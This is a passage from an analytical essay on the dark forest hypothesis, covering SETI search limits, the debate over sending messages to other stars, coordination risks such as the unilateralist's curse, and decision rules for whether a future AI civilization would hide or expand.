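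A species that only wants to hide may also have a reason to kill. A noisy neighbour attracts predators to the area, and moving away is dangerous, so a quiet species might decide to destroy the neighbour even if it doesn't fear it or compete with it for resources. This is the clearest case in which the argument for hiding leads to an argument for attacking, although the attack might attract the attention the species wants to avoid.

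Kent's argument has two weaknesses. First, oxygen makes a living planet easier to find than he assumes. Second, natural selection works because offspring resemble their parents, but a civilization that arises independently inherits nothing from the survivors of earlier attacks, so it may start out as noisy as we did. Predators can shorten this noisy period, but they can't prevent it unless they attack before the civilization develops technology.

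If the nearest predator is 100 light-years away, a new civilization broadcasts for at least 200 years before a strike can arrive. If one such civilization arises in the galaxy every 100 years, signals from an average of at least two would be passing Earth at any time. If one arises every 100,000 years, the average is 0.002, and we should expect silence. Selection therefore explains a completely quiet sky only if new civilizations are rare or their signals are too faint for us to notice.

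### How much of the sky we have searched

Most signals would have been too faint or in the wrong place for our searches. For *A Search for Technosignatures Around 11,680 Stars* (2023), Jean-Luc Margot and colleagues at UCLA used the Green Bank Telescope to look for narrow radio tones, and every signal they detected came from human technology. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 6.6 per cent of stars within about 330 light-years have a transmitter their search could have detected, so as many as one star in fifteen could still have one. To be detectable, a transmitter had to appear about as strong as the Arecibo radar did to someone in its beam.

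They also planted artificial signals in the data to test the software. Their own program found 94 per cent of them, but another, which adds up 51 successive measurements, found only about 6 per cent. Searches that use programs like the second may therefore have missed signals they appeared to rule out.

In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018), Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated what share of the possible radio signals astronomers had looked for, allowing for differences in direction, distance, frequency, strength and timing. The share was about the same as the volume of a hot tub or small swimming pool compared with that of the Earth's oceans.

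Searches for waste heat cover far more stars than targeted radio searches, but can find only enormous projects. In *Project Hephaistos II*, Matías Suazo and colleagues (2024) checked about five million stars, a very small part of the galaxy, for the extra infrared light that a partial shell of collectors would give off. They found seven candidates, all small red stars. Other astronomers then found radio sources close to three of them, which suggests that dusty background galaxies may be producing the infrared light.

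Another survey, by Roger Griffith and colleagues in 2015, examined about 100,000 galaxies as part of the Ĝ project. None was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 gave off enough to be turning more than half of it. Dust heated by young stars can also give off this much infrared heat. If none of these galaxies has a civilization using most of its starlight, such civilizations probably exist in fewer than about three galaxies in 100,000.

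These results are evidence against the existence of civilizations that grow without limit and don't try to hide their heat. They are much weaker evidence about small or careful civilizations, which our telescopes would miss whether those civilizations were afraid or not.

### One civilization that refuses to hide

If civilizations stay silent by choice, a single exception can break the silence. Hunters could enforce it only by stopping nearly every civilization that tried to spread. According to Centauri Dreams, Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that probes moving at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in 650,000 to two million years. If hunters had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each civilization that tried to expand, the chance that none got away would be 37 per cent after a thousand had tried and about one in 22,000 after ten thousand.

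Robin Hanson and three colleagues consider the exceptions in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They define loud aliens as those that expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet aliens as those that do none of this.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" starts from the observation that humanity seems to have arrived early. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so if advanced life depends on several unlikely steps, most of it should appear long after our time. The paper suggests that loud aliens will have filled the universe by then, so a civilization like ours can only arise early, while there is still room. In the model fitted to the data, loud aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. We don't see them because their frontiers travel almost as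 fast as the light that would reveal them, and we might meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

If loud aliens develop from quiet ones, their model also limits how many quiet ones there can be. For us to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever been active in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations must turn loud. For a thousand hidden civilizations, the limit would be about one in ten million. Hunters might be the reason so few succeed, but if most civilizations try to expand, the hunters would have to stop nearly all of them.

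The model rests on assumptions that may be wrong. If planets around small stars can't support advanced life for long, and such life needs few unlikely steps to evolve, then humanity isn't early and its timing doesn't need loud aliens to explain it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, adds that civilizations might expand without being visible, which would make the empty sky weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

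### Two billion years without a strike

Earth's long survival with oxygen in its air is weaker evidence against hunters that attack living worlds than it seems, because every civilization that examines its own past will find that it survived, however common such attacks are.

The date of our arrival avoids some of this bias. If strikes were frequent, the few planets that produced observers would tend to be those where intelligence appeared soon after oxygen, before a strike landed. Suppose a planet stays habitable for three billion years after oxygen builds up, and that without strikes intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in that period. The chance that survivors find at least two billion years of oxygen behind them is then:

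- one in three if there are no strikes
- about 9 per cent if a planet suffers one strike per billion years on average
- about one in 400 if it suffers three per billion years.

We have two billion years behind us, so frequent strikes are unlikely. The limit is looser if intelligence depends on several unlikely steps, because it would then tend to appear late anyway. With three such steps after oxygen, the chance of intelligence appearing this late despite three strikes per billion years rises to about 6 per cent. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a related argument in 2005 from the Earth's relatively late formation. They concluded that external catastrophes that would end life on a planet like ours happen at most about once in a billion years.

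Even three strikes per billion years would mean a risk of only about three in ten million per century. But this estimate doesn't cover hunters that ignore oxygen and strike only when they detect technology. A strike prompted by our radio signals could so far have arrived only from within about fifty light-years, so our survival is hardly any evidence about such hunters in the rest of the galaxy.

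### Rarity, restraint and exploration by AI

The simplest rival explanation is that civilizations are rare or short-lived. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) varies eight quantities that affect whether civilizations meet, and looks for combinations in which the chance of contact is at most 5 per cent. In these combinations, civilizations tend to have a short space age. The other quantities can take almost any value, and the combinations don't fall into distinct groups, so many different kinds of galaxy would look empty to us. Rarity also explains why other galaxies look natural, which a dark forest could explain only if hunters had independently gained control of one galaxy after another.

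Civilizations may also be able to expand but choose not to. Ivliev describes several versions of this idea. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggested that civilizations that grow too fast collapse, so those that last grow slowly or not at all. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will hand major decisions to AI, which will see no point in spreading through the galaxy for prestige or romance. Restraint is as fragile an explanation as voluntary hiding, and it accounts for the absence of settlers better than the absence of signals, since a civilization that stays at home can still broadcast.

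A third explanation, reported in *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026), is that aliens have left exploration to superintelligent AI. Ivliev argues similarly that once AI can build and repair industry away from its home planet, sending small probes to other stars takes so few resources and is so useful that at least one civilization will do it. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in two seconds. Launching one a year for ten thousand years would reach every likely target within a hundred light-years.

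The motive would be insurance. If p is the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything in one place, V is the value a civilization puts on its survival and knowledge, and c is the value of the resources needed to make backups elsewhere, then backups are worthwhile when pV > c, and c is tiny for such a civilization. The probes would be quiet because making backups doesn't require much power or regular communication.

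Ivliev concludes that no old civilization within reach of us got to this stage, since its probes should be here and we have found none. The inference is weak because he expects the probes to be small, inactive and hard to see, and he acknowledges that searches for alien objects in the solar system are underdeveloped. Nobody has searched the Moon or the asteroids carefully enough to rule them out.

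If quiet probes are here, hiding from their owners is useless, but the owners have tolerated us so far. If there are no probes, that suggests there are no old civilizations, which makes hidden hunters less likely.

### How large a base threat is defensible?

The base threat, a neighbour's chance of attacking whatever one does, applies only if there is a neighbour, and silence affects the two questions differently. The starting probabilities and the chances of silence in this example are only illustrations:

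| State of the galaxy | Probability before considering the silence | Chance of silence in that case | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or no other civilizations | 50% | 100% | 76% |
| Many, mostly peaceful | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| Many, with hunters common | 10% | 80% | 12% |

The silence of the sky mainly makes it more likely that we are alone, and it hardly changes the probability that the galaxy is full of hunters. But if there are many civilizations, the silence raises the chance that hunters are common from one in five to one in two, because peaceful civilizations would have had less reason to be quiet. If 30 per cent of civilizations attack in a hunted galaxy and 1 per cent in a peaceful one, the chance that a given neighbour attacks rises from about 7 to about 16 per cent.

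Whether the neighbour was conspicuous or hiding would matter too. A civilization that has been conspicuous for thousands of years is evidence that hunters are rare or ineffective. If such a neighbour were ten times as likely to exist in a peaceful galaxy as in a hunted one, the base threat would fall to about 4 per cent. If the neighbour were carefully hiding, and hiding were nine times as common in a hunted galaxy as in a peaceful one, the base threat would rise to about 27 per cent.

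A simpler calculation gives a similar upper figure. If we assume that every possible share of hostile civilizations is equally likely, and count humanity as one civilization that isn't hostile (which some people would dispute), the chance that the next one is hostile is one in three. We would need to have observed 98 peaceful civilizations to bring the figure down to 1 per cent this way. Someone who believes that civilizations must learn restraint to survive for long could still defend 1 per cent, but nobody has the knowledge needed to justify a much lower figure.

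A decision-maker could therefore defend a base threat of anywhere from about 1 per cent to about one third for a neighbour whose character is unknown. Adding Ou's illustrative 5 per cent chance that a harmless neighbour becomes a lethal threat raises the range to about 6 to 37 per cent. Because the range is so wide, the case for a first strike between equals depends heavily on how reliable the weapons are. The threshold for a first strike is about 30 per cent when strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time and 5 per cent when they succeed 95 per cent of the time.

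The chance that we will suffer an attack is much lower than the base threat. In the example above, there is a 24 per cent chance that the galaxy holds many civilizations, and a 16 per cent chance that any one of them is hostile. To harm us, a hostile civilization would also have to be close enough to notice us and have a weapon that could reach us.

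## The debate over sending messages to other stars

People have been sending messages to other stars for half a century without needing anyone's permission. Whether to send them is the only real decision to which the dark forest argument's advice to hide already applies. Its advice to strike isn't relevant yet, because nobody on Earth can attack another star.

### What people have sent so far

The earliest attempt was in November 1962, when a Soviet radar station at Evpatoria in Crimea sent the planet Venus the Morse code for "Mir" (peace), "Lenin" and "USSR". The main purpose was to test the radar, according to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II*.

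The Arecibo message of 1974 was the first aimed at other stars. It lasted under three minutes and contained 1,679 binary digits, which form a picture when the reader arranges them in 73 rows of 23. According to *On this day in space! Nov. 16, 1974*, it has travelled about 52 of the 25,000 light-years to the star cluster M13. These are the main messages since then:

| Sent | Target | Distance (light-years) | Arrives | Earliest possible reply |
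|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Altair | 16.7 | 2000 | 2017 |
| 1999 | Four Sun-like stars | 52 to 69 | 2051 to 2068 | 2103 |
| 2001 | Six stars | 46 to 68 | 2047 to 2069 | 2093 |
| 2003 | Five stars | 32 to 46 | 2036 to 2049 | 2068 |
| 2008 and 2009 | Gliese 581 | 20.3 | 2029 and 2030 | 2049 |
| 2009 | Teegarden's Star | 12.5 | 2022 | 2034 |
| 2013 | Gliese 526 | 17.6 | 2031 | 2048 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Luyten's Star | 12.4 | 2030 | 2042 |

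Two Japanese astronomers made the Altair message, a set of thirteen pictures that ended with a proposal for a toast. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* reports that Japanese astronomers spent one hour in August 2023 listening for an answer and heard nothing.

Altair is the only star in the table from which any response, friendly or hostile, could have reached us by now. The lack of harm so far is therefore almost no evidence that sending these messages is safe.

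METI International, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, helped send the 2017 message. Its president, Douglas Vakoch, is the best-known advocate of sending such messages, and in *Phoning E.T.* he calls the 2017 message a "prototype" for something we might have to do 100 times or more. METI International then planned to send a message about the climate crisis, with music, in October 2022. According to Big Think, the target was TRAPPIST-1, a star with several planets 39 light-years away, so the message would arrive around 2061.

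Another team has drafted a message for the centre of the galaxy. It would send the message from the Allen Telescope Array in California or from FAST, a 500-metre dish in China, though either would first need special equipment, according to Sibnet's *Ученые подготовили сообщение для контакта с инопланетянами*. Bill Diamond, who runs the SETI Institute, an American centre for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, says in Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026) that nobody is sending messages now because the practice is so controversial.

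### Can anyone dangerous already see us?

Vakoch defended METI in *Nature Physics* in 2016, in an exchange with the science writer Mark Buchanan. His main safety argument was that any civilization able to cross interstellar space and harm us could already detect our radio leakage, so it would learn nothing new from a message.

This is partly right, since a neighbour that could build a beam weapon could probably see our cities. But it may not have looked, and a strong signal would be harder to overlook than faint lights around one star among thousands. A civilization that is harmless when it learns about us may also become dangerous later.

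Supporters of the argument must also explain why we should send anything if everyone who matters already knows about us. One answer is that these others may be waiting for us to speak. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, suggest that if the zoo hypothesis is true, the zookeepers might reveal themselves once we reach some milestone, such as starting a METI programme.

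A message to other stars is safest when its recipients already know about us and are waiting peacefully. Contacting a civilization that hasn't noticed us may bring new benefits, but it also brings a new danger. Advocates of sending messages can't claim that it is safe because everyone has already seen us and also count the benefits of reaching civilizations that haven't.

### If everyone listens and nobody speaks

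Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio engineer who helped organise the messages sent from Evpatoria between 1999 and 2003, named the practice of sending messages to other stars in his 2006 paper *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. He wanted to end the silence by telling our neighbours "You are not alone!" If every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody hears anything, a problem Zaitsev called the SETI paradox. Vakoch adds that people who only listen are relying on somebody else's generosity.

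The paradox is weaker than it sounds because astronomers can also look for leaked radio signals, oxygen and waste heat, which nobody has to send on purpose. Sending our own message would help us find others only if they answered. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, point out that listening is enough if others are already transmitting, so we need to transmit only if they are waiting to hear from us first.

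Some civilization may have to send the first message, but we are a poor choice. Baum and colleagues think any civilization we meet will probably be much older and stronger than ours, because we have had radio for only about a century. An older civilization can take the risk more safely than we can, because it knows more about what is out there and is harder to destroy.

Vakoch also presents METI as an experiment that tests whether a signal brings a reply. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) lists this among the advocates' main arguments, along with the need to try something new after decades of hearing nothing. A reply would be a major discovery, but we would learn very little from silence, because we would hear a reply only if the recipients were listening at the right frequency when the signal arrived and we were listening when their answer came back.

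A serious experiment would take much longer than any so far. Listening to Altair for an hour, forty years after sending a single message, tests very little. To get an answer from stars up to 50 light-years away, a transmitter would have to run for about a century, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate would cost several million dollars.

### Would they be kind?

Contact could bring knowledge. Baum and colleagues think that a much stronger civilization could help solve many of our problems, but that we would almost certainly lose a fight with it.

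Diamond reasons that any civilization with the technology to hear us must have overcome problems like pollution and climate change, and that this would probably have made it benevolent. But Baum and colleagues distinguish a selfish civilization, which values only its own members, from a universalist one, which gives everyone's interests equal weight. Even a selfish civilization could manage its own affairs well enough to avoid destroying itself, and still not care what happened to us.

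Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat who worked on the first rules for responding to an alien signal, adds that a friendly society could become something quite different in the thousands of years between a question and its answer. Understanding the answer would be hard too. Baum and colleagues expect the first exchanges to be about mathematics, because anything subjective about human experience would be difficult to explain.

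Some people hope that contact would save us from dangers of our own making. Universe Today raises the possibility that staying isolated could lead to our extinction. But help from 50 light-years away would arrive at least a century after we ask for it, so we would have to survive the most urgent dangers without it.

### What a deliberate beam adds

The physicist Stephen Hawking was the most famous opponent of METI. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* repeats his warning that an older civilization might control its star's entire energy output and have powers we can't understand. In February 2015, a group that included Brin and Elon Musk signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message. John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, has argued for legal controls on sending messages.

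They worry that a strong beam is easier to notice than ordinary leakage. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how far away several transmitters would be detectable to somebody with a square kilometre of antennas. Lone Signal, the 2013 project that aimed at Gliese 526, comes out at 1.5 light-years, less than halfway to the nearest star. To read its message at Gliese 526, the recipients would need about 140 square kilometres of antennas, or nearly 2,000 dishes the size of Arecibo's. (They could notice the signal with less by adding up its power for longer, but they couldn't read it.)

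The message was so faint partly because it used a wide band. The dish at Evpatoria uses only ten times as much power as Lone Signal did, but the same antennas could pick up a pure tone from it 20,000 light-years away, compared with about 50 light-years for a television station's tone. Most past messages have therefore added little to the risk, but a strong, steady beacon could add a great deal.

Lone Signal paid for this study and asked the researchers to include its transmitter. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say they worked independently, and their result is unfavorable to the project because a message faint enough to be safe is also too faint to be useful.

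*Reworking the SETI Paradox* reports that opponents of messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) call it "reckless endangerment of all mankind" but also say either that nobody will detect our messages or that nobody will understand them. An undetected message is harmless, but one that is detected and not decoded gives away our position without starting a conversation.

The harm would also be irreversible, because we can't take back a message once we send it, whereas if we wait, we can still send one later. Waiting could mean that a friendly neighbour's help comes too late, but a twenty-year delay is short compared with the decades that most of these messages take to arrive.

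### Nobody was asked

According to the astronomer Emma Chapman, the Arecibo message angered people who felt that its senders had no permission to speak for them. The philosopher Chelsea Haramia raises the same objection to METI in general. In her view, a message has to represent all of humanity, other species and future generations, and sending it risks misrepresenting them or harming them without their consent.

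Advocates of messaging can reply to the objection about consent that nobody consented to radar either, and radar is the strongest signal we emit. But radar helps protect the people it puts at risk, for instance by tracking asteroids, while a message mainly satisfies the curiosity of its senders and exposes everyone to the danger. The objection is strong against a powerful beacon but much weaker against a faint message sent to interest schoolchildren in astronomy, which puts hardly anyone at risk.

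Little is known about what the public wants. Peter Hatfield and Leah Trueblood surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain for a paper published in 2021, and about four in ten wanted a team of scientists to decide how to answer an alien message. Elected politicians, a worldwide referendum and a citizens' assembly were each much less popular. But the question was about answering a message, and people might feel differently about sending one first.

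### Weighing benefit against harm

Baum and colleagues sorted the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. They found more ways for contact to go badly than well, but they warned that this doesn't make harm likely, and they gave no probabilities.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues turned the question into a formula. In slightly simplified form, the value of sending a message is

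U = d × (b·B − h·H) + E − C.

The symbols are:

- d is the chance that somebody detects the message.
- b and h are the chances that they respond in a helpful or a harmful way.
- B and H are the sizes of the benefit and the harm.
- E is what we gain even if nobody answers, such as public interest in science.
- C is the cost of transmitting.

The part in brackets no longer applies if civilizations don't last long enough to respond. For example, one early estimate put ten civilizations in the galaxy, each lasting 10,000 years, with the nearest about 15,000 light-years away. A message would then arrive after its senders were gone, and they could never receive a reply.

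If E and C are small, the chance of detection affects how much is at stake but not whether sending is a good idea. Sending is worthwhile if b·B is greater than h·H. If one civilization in a hundred would harm us and the rest would help, sending is worthwhile unless the harm would be at least 99 times as large as the benefit. If a third would harm us and the rest would help, the limit is twice the benefit. If 1 per cent would harm us, 10 per cent would help and the rest would ignore us, the limit is ten times the benefit.

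Most people would think extinction is more than ten times as bad as learning some alien science is good. Someone who expects contact to save humanity from extinction would put the benefit B and the harm H at about the same size, and could favour sending messages even if a third of civilizations were hostile. So the disagreement is as much about what we could gain from contact as about how dangerous other civilizations are.

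Haqq-Misra and colleagues don't estimate any of these quantities. They assume that radio is too useful to give up, conclude that we should keep sending messages fainter than our radio leakage, and leave open whether we should send stronger ones.

*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) argues that nobody can settle whether contact would bring net benefit or net harm. It compares the problem to the halting problem in computer science, which no general procedure can solve. It offers three policies: assume that contact is harmful and stay quiet, assume that it is beneficial and transmit, or both listen and transmit until one of them succeeds. Even without a procedure that always gives the right answer, evidence can change the odds. If a telescope showed that a target star had no planets with life, a message to it would be much less likely to do either harm or good.

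### Ten groups and one mistake

Even if most people who consider sending a message decide against it, one group can send it anyway. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

Suppose that a powerful message would be harmful, and that ten groups can send it. Each group studies the question separately and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the message is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one group sends it. If the groups voted and needed six votes to send, the chance of sending it would be about one in 7,000.

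If ten groups each acted alone, each would need an error rate of about 1 per cent to keep the chance that at least one errs at 10 per cent. With more groups, each one's error rate would have to be lower still. Many rich people, companies and universities could afford a dedicated transmitter costing a few million dollars.

The example assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed argument, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody sends the message would be closer to 10 per cent. Giving every group a veto creates the opposite danger. If the message would do good and each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65 per cent chance that somebody blocks it. However, the groups can reconsider a veto later, while they cannot recall a signal.

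Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. A group that wants to transmit should ask why nobody else with a suitable dish is doing so. The others may just not be interested, but if they considered the idea and rejected it, that is evidence against it.

### Rules for replying, but not for speaking first

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, adopted the best-known rules on contact in 1989 and shortened them in 2010. A task group began revising them again in 2022 because of new ways of searching and a more complicated media environment, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025). More than 350 researchers and practitioners took part, according to an academy press release (2026).

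Under the new version of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, astronomers who detect aliens should confirm the discovery, announce it openly and inform the United Nations. They should not reply until international consultations, through the UN and other representative bodies, have considered whether to do so and what to say. The declaration leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement.

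Neither the 1989 rules nor the revised ones are legally binding. Denning, Garrett and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describe the 1989 rules as a "voluntary framework", and the new ones include no penalties. A footnote in the new rules also excludes messages sent before anyone has detected aliens, so an astronomer who follows them must consult internationally before replying to a civilization but not before sending a message to an undetected one.

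It would make more sense to apply the same rule to unsolicited messages and replies. A strong message to unknown recipients is at least as risky as a reply to a civilization that has revealed something about itself. If that civilization aimed its signal at us, it may already know that we are here.

Several people have proposed institutions or limits for sending messages to other stars. Zaitsev proposed a METI institute and a separate METI study group within the Academy. Paul Shuch and Iván Almár discussed a moratorium in 2007. In 2011, *Costs and Difficulties* called for a moratorium on large-scale messages until there is international agreement. No government has adopted any of these ideas. Governments license radio transmitters mainly to stop them from interfering with one another.

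Haqq-Misra and colleagues think a ban on all transmissions would be impossible to enforce. A ban on powerful beacons would be easier to enforce, because few dishes can send a strong signal to another star and most of them belong to governments or research institutions.

### A legal duty to hide

In *Game Theory in Space*, Jonathan Holle proposes making the dark forest a founding assumption of space law. His Hiding Principle would ban all METI and any broadcast detectable more than five light-years away. He chose that distance because he thinks civilizations that close could talk often enough to build some trust. Alpha Centauri is the only other star system within that range.

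Holle supports this with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer loses little if God doesn't exist. If the forest is real, assuming so may save us, and if it isn't, he thinks we survive either way. But his comparison leaves out the drawbacks of hiding. A strict limit on transmissions would affect the radars that track asteroids and the links to distant spacecraft, and we could miss out on help from a friendly neighbour.

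Holle's limit also wouldn't work as he describes it. He estimates that a transmitter of about 2.5 million watts would be detectable at five light-years, so he would cap power near that level. But his own figures for distance and background noise give about a trillion watts for a signal one hertz wide. More importantly, a cap on power ignores how tightly a dish focuses its beam. The Evpatoria transmitter uses only 100,000 watts, well within his limit, but its tone could be detected thousands of light-years away. A workable law would have to limit how bright a signal looks to someone in its beam, and how long it lasts.

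Holle's second proposal, the Deterrence Principle, is that humanity should build a very powerful transmitter and copy Luo Ji's threat to broadcast an attacker's position. Holle says we could never fully test the transmitter, because a test would give us away. He leaves open how we would tell an attacker that we had it, but the threat can't deter a civilization that doesn't know about it. We would also need to know who was attacking us, and a fast projectile might give us only minutes to find out.

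### How long to wait

A more moderate view is that we should keep quiet for now. Vishal Gajjar, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, compares our situation to being in a pitch-dark forest, where it is unwise to make much noise. In Nautilus' *Why Haven't We Heard from Extraterrestrials Yet?*, he says he wouldn't rule out ever sending messages. He would wait because we lack the technology for a real exchange, are a young species and are too divided.

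Gajjar can hold this view without believing that the galaxy is full of hunters, because it requires only some chance of danger and some prospect that we will be better placed to decide later. The Habitable Worlds Observatory should start looking for signs of life on nearby planets in the 2040s, so we could choose targets with some idea of whether anyone might live there. If people have also settled away from Earth by then, a mistake would be less likely to kill everyone.

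It is hard to know how long to wait before sending messages. Some opponents of METI want us to listen for centuries first, and humanity may always be divided. Advocates could reasonably ask for conditions that we can check, such as a finished survey of the nearest living planets or a self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth. Without such conditions, a delay could become a permanent ban that nobody agreed to.

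## How an aligned superintelligence should choose its visibility

People can choose not to message other stars without giving up much, but an AI civilization would have to give up more to hide, because its waste heat grows with its energy use and the surest way to keep that heat faint is to stay small. Its choice about visibility is therefore mostly a choice about how fast and how far to grow.

### When hiding is worth the price

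*Dark Forest Theory* gives a rule for choosing between openness and hiding. It uses these quantities:

- λR is the chance that somebody detects the civilization if it is open, and λH is the chance if it hides.
- ρD is the risk of destruction once somebody has detected it, and ρ0 is the risk while nobody has.
- M is the loss from extinction.
- B is the benefit of openness, such as help from a friendly neighbour.
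- C is the cost of hiding.

An open civilization's chance of destruction is λR·ρD + (1 − λR)·ρ0. For a hidden one, λH replaces λR. The difference between them is (λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0), the extra risk of being open. Hiding is better when this extra risk, multiplied by M, is greater than everything hiding gives up:

(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C.

Ou doesn't discuss AI, so applying the rule to an AI civilization is an inference. If M, the value of the civilization's whole future, is set to 1, then B and C are shares of that value. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of detection is 50 per cent in the open and 10 per cent in hiding, and that the risk of destruction is 2.1 per cent after detection and 0.1 per cent without it. The open civilization then has a 1.1 per cent chance of destruction and the hidden one 0.3 per cent. The difference is 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.008, so hiding is worth at most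 0.8 per cent of the future's value.

If the civilization has settled many stars, an attack is much less likely to destroy it. Suppose this cuts the gap between ρD and ρ0 from 0.02 to 0.001. Hiding is then worth at most 0.04 per cent of the future. Even if openness made detection certain and hiding made it impossible, hiding would be worth at most 0.1 per cent.

Multiplying the average drop in detection by the average risk from being detected can also exaggerate the value of hiding, because the observers a civilization can hide from are mostly the ones least able to hurt it. Suppose half of all observers are strong and half are weak. Hiding lowers the chance of detection by 10 percentage points for a strong observer and 70 for a weak one. Detection adds 3.9 percentage points of risk from a strong observer and 0.1 from a weak one. The averages are still 0.4 and 0.02, which multiply to 0.8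 percentage points, but the extra risk of openness is (0.1 × 0.039 + 0.7 × 0.001)/2, or about 0.23 percentage points.

### Treating extinction as an unlimited loss

If extinction is infinitely bad, B and C no longer affect the decision, and the slightest extra risk is enough reason to hide. The civilization would have to give up radar, city lights and almost all growth. It would also have to accept a miserable life in underground shelters if that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion.

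A rule that considers only the probability of survival might forbid hiding too. A civilization that stays around one star to avoid notice is easier to destroy, whether by an enemy or by an accident of its own making. Anyone following the rule would have to compare this danger with the danger of being noticed, and the comparison could favour expansion.

A finite loss from extinction, M, can be enough to put survival first. Suppose that everything other than survival is worth between −G and G. The worst outcome in which the civilization survives is then worth −G, and the best one in which it dies is worth G − M, so survival is always preferable if M is greater than 2G. Ou proves that a finite M can guarantee this only if the other gains have an upper limit. With a finite M, a small enough risk of extinction is still worth taking for some other gain.

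Some writing about AI and aliens comes close to treating the loss as unlimited. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI*, a forum post, argues that any non-zero chance of hostile aliens deserves consideration. It does, but a chance of one in a billion may deserve very little. *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI* (Dhillon, 2025) argues that even a superintelligence a million years from now could never be certain that nobody was watching, so it should never fully relax. The rule above doesn't require certainty. If a long survey lowered the chance of a dangerous neighbour from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent, hiding would be worth a thousandth as much, even though a watcher would still be possible.

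### What delay costs

C includes the growth that hiding prevents. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much a civilization loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star powered computers that simulated human minds, each second of delay would forgo about 10²⁹ potential lives. If we count only biological people, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

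Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of expanding quickly, even though delay loses potential well-being. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of what they could support, whereas extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1 per cent of even one billion years is ten million. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never expanding, which is far larger than the loss from expanding late.

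If the future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable throughout, the losses are:

| Delay before expanding | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% |
| 400,000 years | 0.04% |
| 8 million years | 0.8% |

In the first example, where hiding was worth 0.8 per cent of the future, a civilization could put off expansion for up to eight million years. That holds only if the delay removes the extra risk rather than postponing it.

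A civilization loses more by delaying if another is also settling the stars. Suppose two civilizations 10,000 light-years apart both expand at half the speed of light. If they start together, they meet in the middle. If one starts 1,000 years late, its neighbour has already covered 500 light-years, so they meet 250 light-years closer to the late starter, which loses 5 per cent of its reach in that direction. Bostrom also notes that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody will have settled parts of it before we could get there.

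### Stay small and quiet

A civilization could permanently limit its energy use and send no strong signals. This makes most sense if people don't want much more than one solar system can provide. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that we would much rather be certain of having one galaxy to meet our goals than have a 1 per cent chance of having a hundred. If every extra galaxy were as valuable as the first, the two options would be equally good. The value people get from resources may therefore level off as resources grow, possibly well before they reach a galaxy.

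If hiding is worth at most 0.8 per cent of the future, staying small forever is justified only if a future on a small fraction of one star's light is at least 99.2 per cent as good as a future among the stars. Some people would accept that, but a utilitarian who counts the potential lives that 10¹³ stars could support would say that staying small gives up nearly everything.

Hiding also gets less effective over time. If a quiet civilization has a one-in-10,000 chance of being noticed each century, the chance that somebody has noticed it reaches about 63 per cent after a million years. It would still be concentrated around one star then, and an attack could destroy it.

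Dhillon applies the policy to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, in a proposal called SCOPE (Strategic Co-evolution Protection Envelope). Dhillon assumes that older civilizations might destroy a machine intelligence that breaks away from its makers, but might ignore biological life because it spreads slowly. A young AGI should therefore keep its energy use and signals within the range that ordinary human progress would explain, expand only through human projects such as a lunar base, and avoid sudden leaps.

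The disguise may not work. A distant observer sees a planet's heat and radio signals, and these look much the same whether people or machines produce them. A hunter worried about a technological explosion would have reason to fear a fast-growing human society too. SCOPE would help only if watchers could tell machines from people and attacked only the machines.

### Expand fast and accept being seen

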